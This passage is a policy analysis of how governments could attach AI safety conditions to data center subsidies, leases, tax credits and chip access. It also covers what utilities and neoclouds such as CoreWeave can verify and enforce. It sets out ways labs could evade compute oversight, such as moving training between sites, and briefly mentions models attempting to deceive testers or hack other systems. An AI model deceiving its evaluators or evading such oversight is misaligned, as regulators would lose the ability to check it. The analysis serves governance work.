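A recent dispute over transportation grants shows the risk of adding unrelated terms. In 2025 the federal government added conditions on diversity programs and cooperation with immigration enforcement to new airport grant agreements, according to a *Regulatory Alert* from the airport executives' association, AAAE. Kaplan Kirsch's *Airport Law Digest 2025 Year In Review* (2026) reports that a federal court later invalidated the immigration condition on transportation grants nationwide. The states that sued had argued that Congress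 never gave the Department of Transportation power over immigration enforcement.

A requirement to test AI models could face a similar objection if the Department of Energy added it to a loan for a gas plant. The Department could reply that it is lending partly to help the country compete in AI. That argument would be stronger if Congress added secure AI development to section 1706's purpose when it reauthorized the program.

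The Constitution also limits conditions that affect speech. Congress offered money to groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck down that condition by six votes to two in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013). It held that the government could choose which activities to fund, but could not use the funding to control what the groups said outside the funded program.

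A state could therefore refuse an exemption for servers used to train untested models, because the condition would define what the exemption supports. But it almost certainly could not constitutionally require a lab to endorse its AI policy in return for the same exemption.

A rule on releasing models is harder to classify. Courts have not settled when a model or its output counts as a lab's speech. Even if a release is speech, a rule limited to models trained on subsidized servers is more closely tied to the program than one covering every model the lab makes. But a lab may train one model at several sites and move it between them, so even the narrower rule could affect work the state did not subsidize.

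### State conditions and federal preemption

Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict or where Congress has reserved a subject for itself. A state can sometimes avoid preemption by acting as a buyer or owner, because courts let it manage its own purchases much as a private company would. Three Supreme Court cases about labor law show that whether a subsidy condition qualifies for this exception depends on what the state is trying to achieve.

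| Case | What the state did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould (1986) | Refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years | Preempted, because the state was punishing violations that Congress had left to a federal board |
| Boston Harbor (1993) | Required contractors on a public cleanup project to follow a labor agreement | Allowed, because the state was managing its own construction project |
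| Chamber of Commerce v. Brown (2008) | Barred employers from using certain state funds to support or oppose union organizing | Preempted, because the state was pursuing its own labor policy |

A state that buys a chatbot for its tax office can require a tested model, much as Massachusetts could choose terms for its own project. A sales tax exemption is closer to Brown, because the state is not buying anything from the data center. If the state used the exemption to influence every model a lab released, a court would have good reason to treat the condition as regulation.

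Those cases, however, depended on a detailed federal labor statute. Without a federal law on the same subject, a state condition on AI testing has much less to conflict with. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, December 2, 2026) reported that states were still making rules without comprehensive federal legislation. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

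The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could preempt a law such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

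The group is right that an executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given it. The administration can still discourage states from adopting their own rules. The White House opposed a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

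The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would create a clearer conflict. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Section 9(b) would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill would preserve state procurement rules, but a condition on a tax exemption is not obviously procurement. If a state required a lab to publish safety tests in return for an exemption, the lab could therefore argue that Section 9(b) blocks the requirement. The state could answer that a company free to decline the exemption has no obligation. That answer is risky because the companies in Gould and Brown could also have given up the state's money.

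One of the bill's sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep rules that protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by November 29. Under her version, a demanding condition on a tax exemption would be more likely to survive than a weak one.

If the current Congress does not pass the bill, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may move faster than Congress. A state that adds AI terms to its exemption in 2027 should therefore write them so that the rest of the agreement stays in force if a later federal law overrides one.

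### Contracts already signed

Governments usually attach new conditions to new support. The 2025 airport terms, for example, were part of new grant agreements. A company that already has the support it was promised has little reason to accept more duties, as St. Joseph County found when it asked Amazon to reconsider its abatement.

Even a willing recipient cannot change its contract with a customer unless the customer agrees. Suppose Texas told a neocloud to add a testing clause to an existing five-year contract or lose its sales tax exemption. The customer could refuse the clause or demand a lower price in return. If the neocloud cut off the customer to satisfy the state, it might have to pay damages for breaking the contract.

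The neocloud would probably give up the exemption. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips rented for $3 an hour, the exemption saves it $50 million a year, while the customer pays it about $2.1 billion a year. Even if the state also reclaimed five years of tax relief, the neocloud would repay $250 million, which is less than two months' revenue.

The FAA tries to deal with this problem before an airport signs a lease. Its assurances forbid an airport to give away rights it needs to comply with them, and require it to buy out, end or change other parties' rights that interfere. The agency's compliance manual, *Order 5190.6C* (2026), warns that property interests granted to tenants can restrict an airport's ability to meet its federal obligations. The FAA therefore does not accept deals that give a developer an option to buy airport land covered by those obligations.

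The FAA's civil rights clause also requires contractors to follow the listed laws "as they may be amended from time to time". When Congress changes one of those laws, the contractor's duty changes without a new contract. A data center agreement could do the same by requiring labs to follow the state's testing standard as amended. Labs and their lenders would want limits on this open-ended promise, such as a cap on compliance costs or a right to leave if the standard became much stricter.

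A legislature can also change the law for everyone, including companies with existing contracts. The Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts state laws that substantially impair contracts, but courts often uphold such laws if they serve a significant public purpose by reasonable means. Courts look more closely when a state tries to escape its own promises, so a general safety law for AI labs would be easier to defend than a law adding duties only to companies with signed abatements. The federal government can also change its policies, but in United States v. Winstar (1996) the Supreme Court held it liable for damages after a new law broke its agreements with savings banks.

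Without such a law, a government usually has to wait for a company to need something new. OpenAI's affiliate signed 15-year leases in Milam County in January 2026, so a condition imposed at renewal could not begin there before 2041. Other opportunities may come sooner, such as when a site expands, a utility asks to add projects to its federal guarantee, or a new tenant applies for a tax exemption. Anthropic appears to have replaced earlier occupants at two Texas sites, and each change required a new registration with the state. Texas could have asked Anthropic for a promise then if its law had allowed it.

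## What a landlord, utility or neocloud can observe and enforce

If Texas had obtained a promise from Anthropic about how it trains its models, the state would still have needed a way to check that Anthropic kept it. The companies that supply a lab's electricity, buildings and chips are obvious candidates to do the checking, because they deal with the lab every day and can cut off its supply.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, treats a cloud company as a regulatory intermediary that checks on its customers for the government. Its tasks could include securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers' identities, classifying workloads (for example, telling training from other uses) and measuring how much computing each customer uses. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for reporting some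 of this information. Two contracts that CoreWeave signed later that year, with OpenAI and Meta, are a practical test of how many of these tasks a neocloud can perform.

### Electricity and the building

A utility knows how much electricity a site uses and when. A regulator can use that information to estimate the largest training run the site could support. Suppose each AI chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A 100-megawatt site could run 50,000 of these chips and reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, in about 23 days. A 1-megawatt site would need more than six years. Electricity records could help a regulator rule out small sites as locations for a run of that size.

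A landlord, utility or neocloud can't prove that a large site is training a model, because the same chips could be answering users' questions. The timing of the site's power use gives some clues. Demand for a chatbot rises and falls with its users' day, while a large training run keeps most of its chips busy for weeks, with brief dips in power use when they all pause together. But a utility that measures use in half-hour blocks will miss dips lasting a few seconds. Batteries can also smooth out the site's power draw, and a site with its own power plant may take only part of its electricity through the utility's meter.

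A landlord can learn more about the equipment. If it operates the building, as Crusoe does at Abilene, its staff can see deliveries, racks, cooling loads and who enters. They could count servers and notice when a new type of chip arrives. If the tenant runs the building, the landlord may be able to make only the inspections the lease allows. In Milam County, SB Energy has to build to OpenAI's design, so it must know roughly how much equipment each building can hold, but it does not need to know what OpenAI trains there.

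Utilities and landlords can impose powerful but imprecise penalties. Cutting the power to a building stops a training run, but it also interrupts service to chatbot users and other customers who depend on the same servers. A utility can generally disconnect a customer only for reasons set out in its tariff or in law. A landlord that evicts its tenant loses the rent it needs to repay its construction loan.

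### What a neocloud can see

A neocloud knows which company signed the contract, how many chips of each type it reserved, and for how long. It can therefore calculate the most computing the customer could have used. In the example above, a lab that reserved 10,000 chips for 30 days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a quarter of the FRONTIER Act threshold.

How much more the neocloud knows depends on the service. In a managed service, its software receives each computing job and assigns it to chips, so the neocloud can record how many chips a job uses and how long it runs. This helps distinguish a two-month training run from millions of short requests.

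CoreWeave's May 2025 contract with OpenAI is for *bare metal*, meaning physical servers on which the customer installs and manages its own software. OpenAI can assign jobs to chips itself, without CoreWeave's software recording them. OpenAI can also reserve a fixed number of machines for its exclusive use. It pays for these machines whether they are busy or idle, so CoreWeave can calculate the bill without a record of individual jobs.

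The contract also limits what CoreWeave can learn. CoreWeave may collect statistics about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, but they must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data. It may read OpenAI's files only when a law or binding official demand requires it, and it has no right to search them for legal problems. CoreWeave could still estimate OpenAI's total computing by multiplying the number of chips by hours and utilization. It would be harder to tell what kind of work the chips were doing, and using the permitted statistics to do so might breach the contract unless the law required it.

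CoreWeave has more freedom under its 2025 agreement with Meta, which covers managed services as well as basic infrastructure. It may monitor Meta's use of the service and compile statistics that do not identify Meta. A state that wanted a report naming Meta would need a separate legal basis.

Even a detailed record of computing jobs would not show whether a model is dangerous. CoreWeave might know that 50,000 chips had been in use for two months, but someone would have to test the resulting model to learn whether it could help an attacker hack a power company.

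A neocloud also sees only its own share of a lab's computing. If a lab ran 6 × 10²⁵ operations on each of two providers' hardware, the total would exceed 10²⁶, but neither provider could tell from its own records. The neocloud's customer may also be another cloud company that resells the capacity to a lab the neocloud cannot identify.

### What CoreWeave can enforce

The acceptable use policy in a cloud contract lists what customers may not do with the service. In principle, a government could ask a neocloud to add a rule on AI testing to its policy and cut off labs that broke it, but CoreWeave has agreed not to do that to OpenAI.

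| Term | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance | OpenAI must follow all applicable laws | Meta must follow all applicable laws |
| Breach of the acceptable use policy | OpenAI covers third-party claims against CoreWeave, which cannot terminate the contract for this | CoreWeave can terminate if the breach is material and Meta does not correct it in time |
| Grounds for suspension | Court or law enforcement orders, binding demands from a regulator, agreed outages, events beyond the companies' control, and nonpayment | Emergency maintenance, network security, official orders and nonpayment |
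| After CoreWeave terminates for breach | Service continues for a transition period of undisclosed length | Meta owes all remaining fees, minus what CoreWeave earns by reselling the capacity |

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave bars termination even for unlawful use. OpenAI still has a financial reason to comply, because its liability for third-party claims arising from unlawful use or a breach of the policy is uncapped. But this matters only when someone brings a claim, so a lab that skipped a safety test and harmed nobody would probably owe CoreWeave nothing.

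CoreWeave also cannot change the rules that apply to OpenAI by updating the policy on its website, because OpenAI's contract uses the version attached to the contract. Meta's contract refers to the policy on the website, so CoreWeave may be able to add a rule later, though Meta could dispute a major change. Customers on CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* accept the policy in effect when they create an account. OpenAI therefore has more protection from new conditions than a small customer does, although a government is far more likely to want to regulate OpenAI's models.

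The suspension terms give governments one clear way to interrupt OpenAI's service. CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI to obey a "legally binding demand" from a regulatory agency with oversight authority over CoreWeave or its affiliates. A national AI regulator could make such a demand if a statute gave it power over cloud companies. A county that has only granted a tax abatement would struggle to do so, because a promise in a tax agreement is not obviously a regulator's demand. The county could ask a court to enforce the promise, and CoreWeave could suspend service if the court issued an injunction that expressly required it. CoreWeave would have to restore service as soon as possible and cooperate with OpenAI's reasonable requests to challenge the order.

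CoreWeave might also lose money by obeying a regulator's demand to suspend OpenAI's service. OpenAI stops paying during such a suspension unless its own breach of the contract is the sole cause. If a regulator ordered a precautionary pause and OpenAI had not breached the contract, CoreWeave would lose the revenue. A law could avoid this by requiring the lab to keep paying during a pause.

### Debt, customers and scarce capacity

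CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of the company's revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The equivalent figure for Nebius, a rival neocloud, was 33%. The companies identify such customers by letter in their filings, so the figures do not show whether CoreWeave's largest is OpenAI, Meta or another company. In its annual filing for 2025, quoted in *Primary documents*, CoreWeave attributed about 67% of that year's revenue to a limited number of customers.

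CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million, but it had $846 million of net interest costs and lost $709 million overall. Its largest customer accounted for 30% of revenue, or about $1.1 billion in the quarter and $12 million a day. If CoreWeave suspended service to that customer and received no payment, it would lose revenue equal to the quarter's operating income in 17 days. It would still owe interest and most of its rent, and it has debts that IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) puts at $46.9 billion.

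Lenders also have an interest in these contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $2.6 billion in July 2025 to build infrastructure for OpenAI, according to *Project finance for AI data center construction*, an unsigned post on a legal blog. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha includes OpenAI's March 2025 contract among its defined terms. If CoreWeave cut off a customer whose payments support a loan, it could have trouble repaying the lender. OpenAI is also a shareholder, because CoreWeave (2025) agreed to issue it $350 million of stock as part of the March deal.

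These figures suggest that CoreWeave would avoid suspending a large customer unless the law left it no choice. The shortage of computing makes suspension less risky, because CoreWeave could rent the chips to someone else. In August, chief executive Michael Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). In November, he told analysts that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back (Gulf News, 2026, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*).

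CoreWeave could profit by replacing a customer whose contract predates its recent price increases. It raised prices across its products by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia. But OpenAI's contract makes replacement difficult. Suspending service could also alarm other labs, and nine of the ten leading model providers are CoreWeave customers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. CoreWeave has little to gain by taking that risk to enforce a local subsidy condition.

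A shortage also makes it expensive for a lab to leave. If the second price increase came on top of the first, prices rose by 37.5% in total. A lab paying the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier would then pay about $4.13. For 100,000 chips rented for 80% of the year, the difference is about $790 million a year. This assumes the lab has a contract at the old price and other providers charge as much as CoreWeave now does. The lab might also have to pay early. In November, CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months.

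By comparison, the lab's share of the tax saving on those chips was $25 million a year in the earlier example. Because replacement is so expensive, a government has more influence than the value of its tax break suggests. A lab would probably accept a condition costing tens of millions of dollars if the only alternative were to give up the site.

### Moving work between sites

A lab with several sites can also avoid a condition by moving the restricted work to another site. Suppose it trains models at a subsidized site in Texas and runs its chatbot at an unsubsidized site elsewhere. If Texas imposes a condition on training, the lab can run the chatbot in Texas and train at the other site. It keeps all its capacity, and the landlord, neocloud and utility in Texas keep their customer, so none of them has a reason to object.

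Moving a model takes little time. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 16 terabytes, assuming 16 bytes per parameter to include the information needed to resume training. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could copy it in about 21 minutes. Training data can take longer, but a lab can copy it to several sites in advance.

Cloud companies are making such moves easier. In its second-quarter results, CoreWeave (2026) promoted private fiber links to other large clouds, starting with Google's, and software for managing AI work across providers. These products have ordinary commercial uses, such as balancing cost and reliability, but they also make it easier to avoid conditions tied to a particular site.

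The largest training runs are harder to relocate because they need tens of thousands of compatible chips with very fast connections between them, and few sites have that many. A second site also has to be available at the right time, and engineers may need to adapt the software if its chips are different. But the largest labs are also the most likely to have a second site. Anthropic, for example, has Texas registrations and contracts with Lambda and Nscale. It also signed a multiyear agreement with CoreWeave in April 2026 for several types of Nvidia chip at US data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026).

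### Five conditions tested

A site duty applies to what happens at one data center, such as keeping its servers secure. A company-wide duty applies wherever the lab works, such as testing every model above a certain size before release. The table assumes that a government attaches each condition to support for a single site.

| Condition | Who can verify it | Who can enforce it | Could the lab avoid it by using another site? |
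|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the end user | The landlord or neocloud for its own customer; each reseller for the next one | The government, by withholding support until it has the name | Yes, but disclosure costs too little to justify moving |
| Physical and cyber security | The landlord for the building, the neocloud for its systems, and an auditor for both | The government against the landlord or neocloud | Partly, because copies of the model elsewhere may have weaker protection |
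| Reporting incidents | The neocloud for breaches of its own systems; usually only the lab for dangerous model behavior | The government against whichever company has the duty to report | Yes, for incidents elsewhere |
| Independent model evaluation | An evaluator with access to the model; the neocloud can check only the certificate | The government, or the neocloud if its contract allows | Yes, by training and running the model elsewhere |
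| Pausing a training run | The neocloud can see chips go idle, but only the lab's records can show that the run has not moved | A regulator or court through the neocloud; a utility only by cutting power | Yes, by resuming from a saved copy |

Naming the end user is the easiest condition to apply, but it has to be a legal requirement because CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI treats even the agreement's existence as confidential. CoreWeave can disclose confidential information when a law or official order requires it, but a voluntary promise to a county might not qualify. The government should also ask for the name of every company in the chain, since the neocloud may know only the first buyer.

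Security is the condition that best matches what intermediaries already do. CoreWeave has promised OpenAI that it will maintain security standards, monitor its own systems and report security incidents to OpenAI. A government could require an outside audit of this work. But CoreWeave can't secure the software that OpenAI manages, so OpenAI would need a separate obligation to protect its accounts and models. Better physical security at a Texas site also wouldn't protect a copy of the model stored in Ohio.

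What a requirement to report incidents covers depends on how the law defines an incident. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI and Meta focus on unauthorized access to information, loss of information, and security failures, which would not ordinarily include a model's attempt to deceive its testers. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave within 72 hours of learning about a security incident that affects the service, but this clause doesn't require either company to tell a state. The Meta agreement bars CoreWeave from telling regulators about a security incident without Meta's approval, unless the law requires CoreWeave to do so.

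An independent evaluator needs the lab's cooperation to test the model and, for some tests, to examine how the lab trained it. A neocloud could ask for a certificate of the evaluation without seeing the model. The certificate would have to identify the exact version tested, since a lab can change a model afterward. CoreWeave has no right to inspect OpenAI's files to check that the model matches the certified version.

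Pausing a training run is the hardest of the five to verify. The lab may idle its chips at one site but continue the run at another, or it may stop the run and keep the chips busy with permitted work. A regulator would need the lab's training records, and probably access to its other sites, to tell whether the run had stopped.

A government could try to extend the condition to any model trained even partly at the subsidized site. The condition would then still apply if a lab trained the first version in Texas and the next in Ohio. But someone would have to trace which models descend from that first version, and the lab could still avoid the condition by keeping the whole project out of Texas.

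A company-wide duty removes the incentive to move work between sites, but the lab has to accept it or a law has to impose it. A neocloud could still help by refusing to sign or extend a contract until the lab showed a current evaluation certificate. The check would have to come first because, under terms like those between CoreWeave and OpenAI, the neocloud could not later suspend the lab just for letting the certificate expire.

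## Agreements and laws that bind the lab directly

A government that wants a duty to apply wherever a lab works can withhold support until the lab itself signs an agreement. It can also make access to chips or new data centers depend on following rules for AI, or regulate the lab without offering it anything.

### Leases on federal land

President Joe Biden came close to requiring a lab's signature. On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three federal sites, if possible, where companies could build data centers capable of developing state-of-the-art models.

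Companies would pay fair market value for the land and cover every other cost, including environmental reviews and new transmission lines. In return, the government would speed up their projects by prioritizing their federal permits, which agencies aimed to finish by the end of 2025, and helping them find a grid connection.

Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned at the site and propose security measures. Winners would then accept lease or contract terms, as far as the law and the national interest allowed.

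| Subject | Duty | Who owed it |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal cyber, supply-chain and physical security standards, including for model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) | Companies under contract |
| Model evaluation | Sign a memorandum of understanding with the federal AI Safety Institute for joint research and evaluations of models' national security and other significant risks | Owners or operators of the data center |
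| Investors | Report who finances the site and the models running there, and limit the role of anyone the departments reject on security grounds | Companies under contract |
| Government use | Join regular assessments of the models' national security implications, and offer the government access on terms no worse than market rates | Owners or operators |
| Small firms | Plan to offer spare computing power to startups on nondiscriminatory terms | Owners or operators |
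| Electricity | Secure enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | Builders, owners and operators |
| Chips | Buy an appropriate share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use | AI developers that own and operate the data center |

The target was to start construction by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027.

The evaluation duty covered models "developed, acquired, modified, run, or stored at the site", so it applied even if a lab trained a model in another state and used the federal site only to run it for customers. A lab could still avoid the duty by keeping a risky model off the site entirely.

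The terms left a bigger gap for labs that rent, because they bound only the companies that signed with the departments. The order let one company own the site and another operate it. At a site arranged like Abilene, Crusoe's project company and Oracle might have signed, but OpenAI, as Oracle's customer, would not have had to. Oracle does not control OpenAI's models, so it would have needed a matching promise from OpenAI to offer them to evaluators. The departments could have closed the gap by barring any lab from training at the site until it had also signed the memorandum.

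The duties were also modest. A memorandum of understanding usually states intent and is not an enforceable contract. The order set no standard for models and gave the institute no power to delay a release. It required penalties only in separate rules on protecting computing hardware, and left other remedies to the lease.

The order lasted 190 days. President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. His replacement order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), requires the Commerce Department to launch an initiative to support qualifying projects financially, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The section on that support sets no duties for AI developers.

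The revocation came about three weeks after the departments' deadline for choosing winners. A lease signed before then would probably have kept its terms, because revoking an order does not by itself change an existing contract.

The Department of Energy's lease of federal land in Pike County is the kind of deal the order was meant to cover. The order would have required SB Energy, as the campus's owner and operator, to sign the memorandum on evaluating OpenAI's models. OpenAI's affiliate would have had to sign only if the Department counted a tenant running its own servers as an operator.

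Congress may ban data centers on public land, which would remove the government's chance to set terms as the landlord. At least a dozen Democrats have proposed or endorsed such bans, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026).

### OpenAI's request for a federal tax credit

OpenAI has asked for federal support that it could receive directly. In October 2025, its chief global affairs officer urged the White House to work with Congress to expand the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit to AI data centers, server production and grid components (Lehane, 2025). Congress created the credit for semiconductor manufacturing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly repeated the request in November (Business Day, 2025).

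The credit is worth 35% of the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). On the $40,000 chip in the earlier example, that would be $14,000, compared with $2,500 from the Texas sales tax exemption. For 100,000 chips, the credit would be worth $1.4 billion and the exemption $250 million. A lab that claimed the credit itself would have a financial reason to accept far more expensive conditions than Texas could demand. Because the credit is federal, the lab also could not get better terms by moving to another state.

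But an investment credit normally goes to whoever owns the new property. In Milam County, SB Energy could claim it for the buildings, and OpenAI's affiliate could claim it for any servers it bought. At Abilene, Oracle would have the stronger claim to the credit for servers, and OpenAI would again be only a customer. Congress would have to deny Oracle the credit until OpenAI signed in order to bind OpenAI there.

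A company that claims the existing credit for a chip factory generally has to repay it if the company materially expands chip manufacturing in China within ten years, so the condition already covers conduct outside the subsidized factory. Congress could set a similar condition for AI, requiring a lab to repay its credit if it released an untested model, wherever it had trained that model. If a federal testing body issued certificates for tested models, the tax agency would not need to judge the models itself.

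OpenAI presented the request as industrial policy. Lehane argued that a broader credit would lower the cost of capital and reduce the risk of early investment. In November 2025, the Senate Banking Committee published a letter objecting that OpenAI wanted to repurpose a credit for semiconductor supply chains to subsidize its own data centers. The Bloomberg Government commentary *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* argued that Congress should tie any support to "clear and measurable public benefit requirements". Congress could include AI testing among those requirements, though it would have to define a passing result.

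### Making chips depend on AI rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to advanced chips as the incentive. A company that refused to join a regulatory scheme for frontier AI would not be allowed to accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. His scheme would develop in four phases:

- Labs would notify the government before large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and might eventually need approval to begin.
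- They would report how they protect their models and data centers, under rules that grew stricter as the risks rose.
- Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers. They might also send cryptographic challenges to random chips, since a chip that answered late might be busy with an unreported run.
- Independent bodies would test models, and regulators could eventually decide whether to allow their release.

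Belfield proposes an international Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country would have to regulate frontier AI to a certified standard before it could import advanced chips.

Chips give a government more influence over labs than land or tax relief does, because a lab that dislikes one county's terms can go to another but cannot easily find another source of the most advanced chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain are each performed by only one to three companies.

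The plan would have to cover renting chips as well as buying them, or a lab could avoid joining by renting from a neocloud. American export controls have had the same problem. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to Lau and colleagues. The rule concerns who may use the chips, not whether a model is safe, but it shows that a government can regulate how a chip is used after it is sold.

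Belfield's plan also depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. He accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it. Withholding new chips also would not immediately stop a lab that already had enough for its next model. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

### The data center moratorium

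Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt AI data center construction until Congress regulates AI. Sanders introduced the Senate bill on March 25, 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The bill, published as the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, covers any data center used to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Work on these sites could not begin or continue, and companies could not upgrade existing ones. The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met these conditions:

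- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers share the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each site.
- No government subsidizes the construction, upgrading or operation of a new or upgraded site.
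- The sites create union jobs with strong labor standards.

The freeze would apply equally to a lab's own campus and a neocloud's. But it would not require a lab to test anything, and labs could keep training in finished data centers. Their duties would begin only when Congress passed the laws that ended the freeze. Until then, companies with finished data centers could probably charge more, because labs would be competing for a nearly fixed supply.

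Ending the freeze would also mean that governments could no longer influence labs by attaching conditions to tax breaks for new data centers, because there would be no such tax breaks. Federal approval of AI products would take their place. The bill does not make clear whether a federal loan to a utility such as Georgia Power would count as a subsidy for the data centers it supplies.

The Secretary of Energy could enforce the bill with subpoenas and inspections, and could withhold future permits from companies that broke the rules, but the text sets no fines. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. Belfield's agreement would restrict exports in a similar way, but it would have an international body certify countries.

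The bill's prospects have improved, but it is still unlikely to become law soon. In March the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance (carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Democrats have since won both chambers. On November 17 a group of House members and members-elect, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, urged passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). In July Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, had threatened a national moratorium if AI did not get guardrails (Siegel, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, 2026).

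The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats by Lau and colleagues' count, too few to overcome a Senate filibuster or override a veto without Republican votes. Trump would probably veto the bill, since he has pushed for more data centers. Companies could still accept a milder AI safety law to avoid this one, especially if their campuses are only partly built.

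### Laws that apply without a subsidy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and release a report on each new frontier model. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

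The law counts all the computing used for a model, whoever owns the chips, so a lab cannot avoid the law by splitting a training run between neoclouds or moving it to another site.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 also addresses AI developers directly, whether or not they have received public support.

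The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties apply to a lab that offers its model in the EU even if it trained the model in Texas. The European Commission can fine the lab and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the market.

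The maximum penalty is $1 million for a violation of SB 53 and $3 million for a repeat violation of the RAISE Act. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a lab with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. A lab that had bought 100,000 chips tax-free in Texas could owe $250 million if it lost the exemption and had to repay the tax. A subsidy condition could therefore carry a larger financial penalty than either American statute.

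A separate bill in Congress would go much further than any of these laws. According to *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026), a hostile investor commentary, it would pause work on every AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. Reckless violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Neither chamber had held a hearing on the bill by early November.

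Lori Trahan's planned changes to the FRONTIER Act are less drastic. Lau and colleagues report that the changes would require labs to undergo audits and disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop new models largely without people.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company committed to:

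- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give an independent board committee responsibility for making sure that problems are fixed

The accord names the labs themselves, so it covers Anthropic whether it trains in a leased building or on rented servers. But the accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still claim to have kept its promise.

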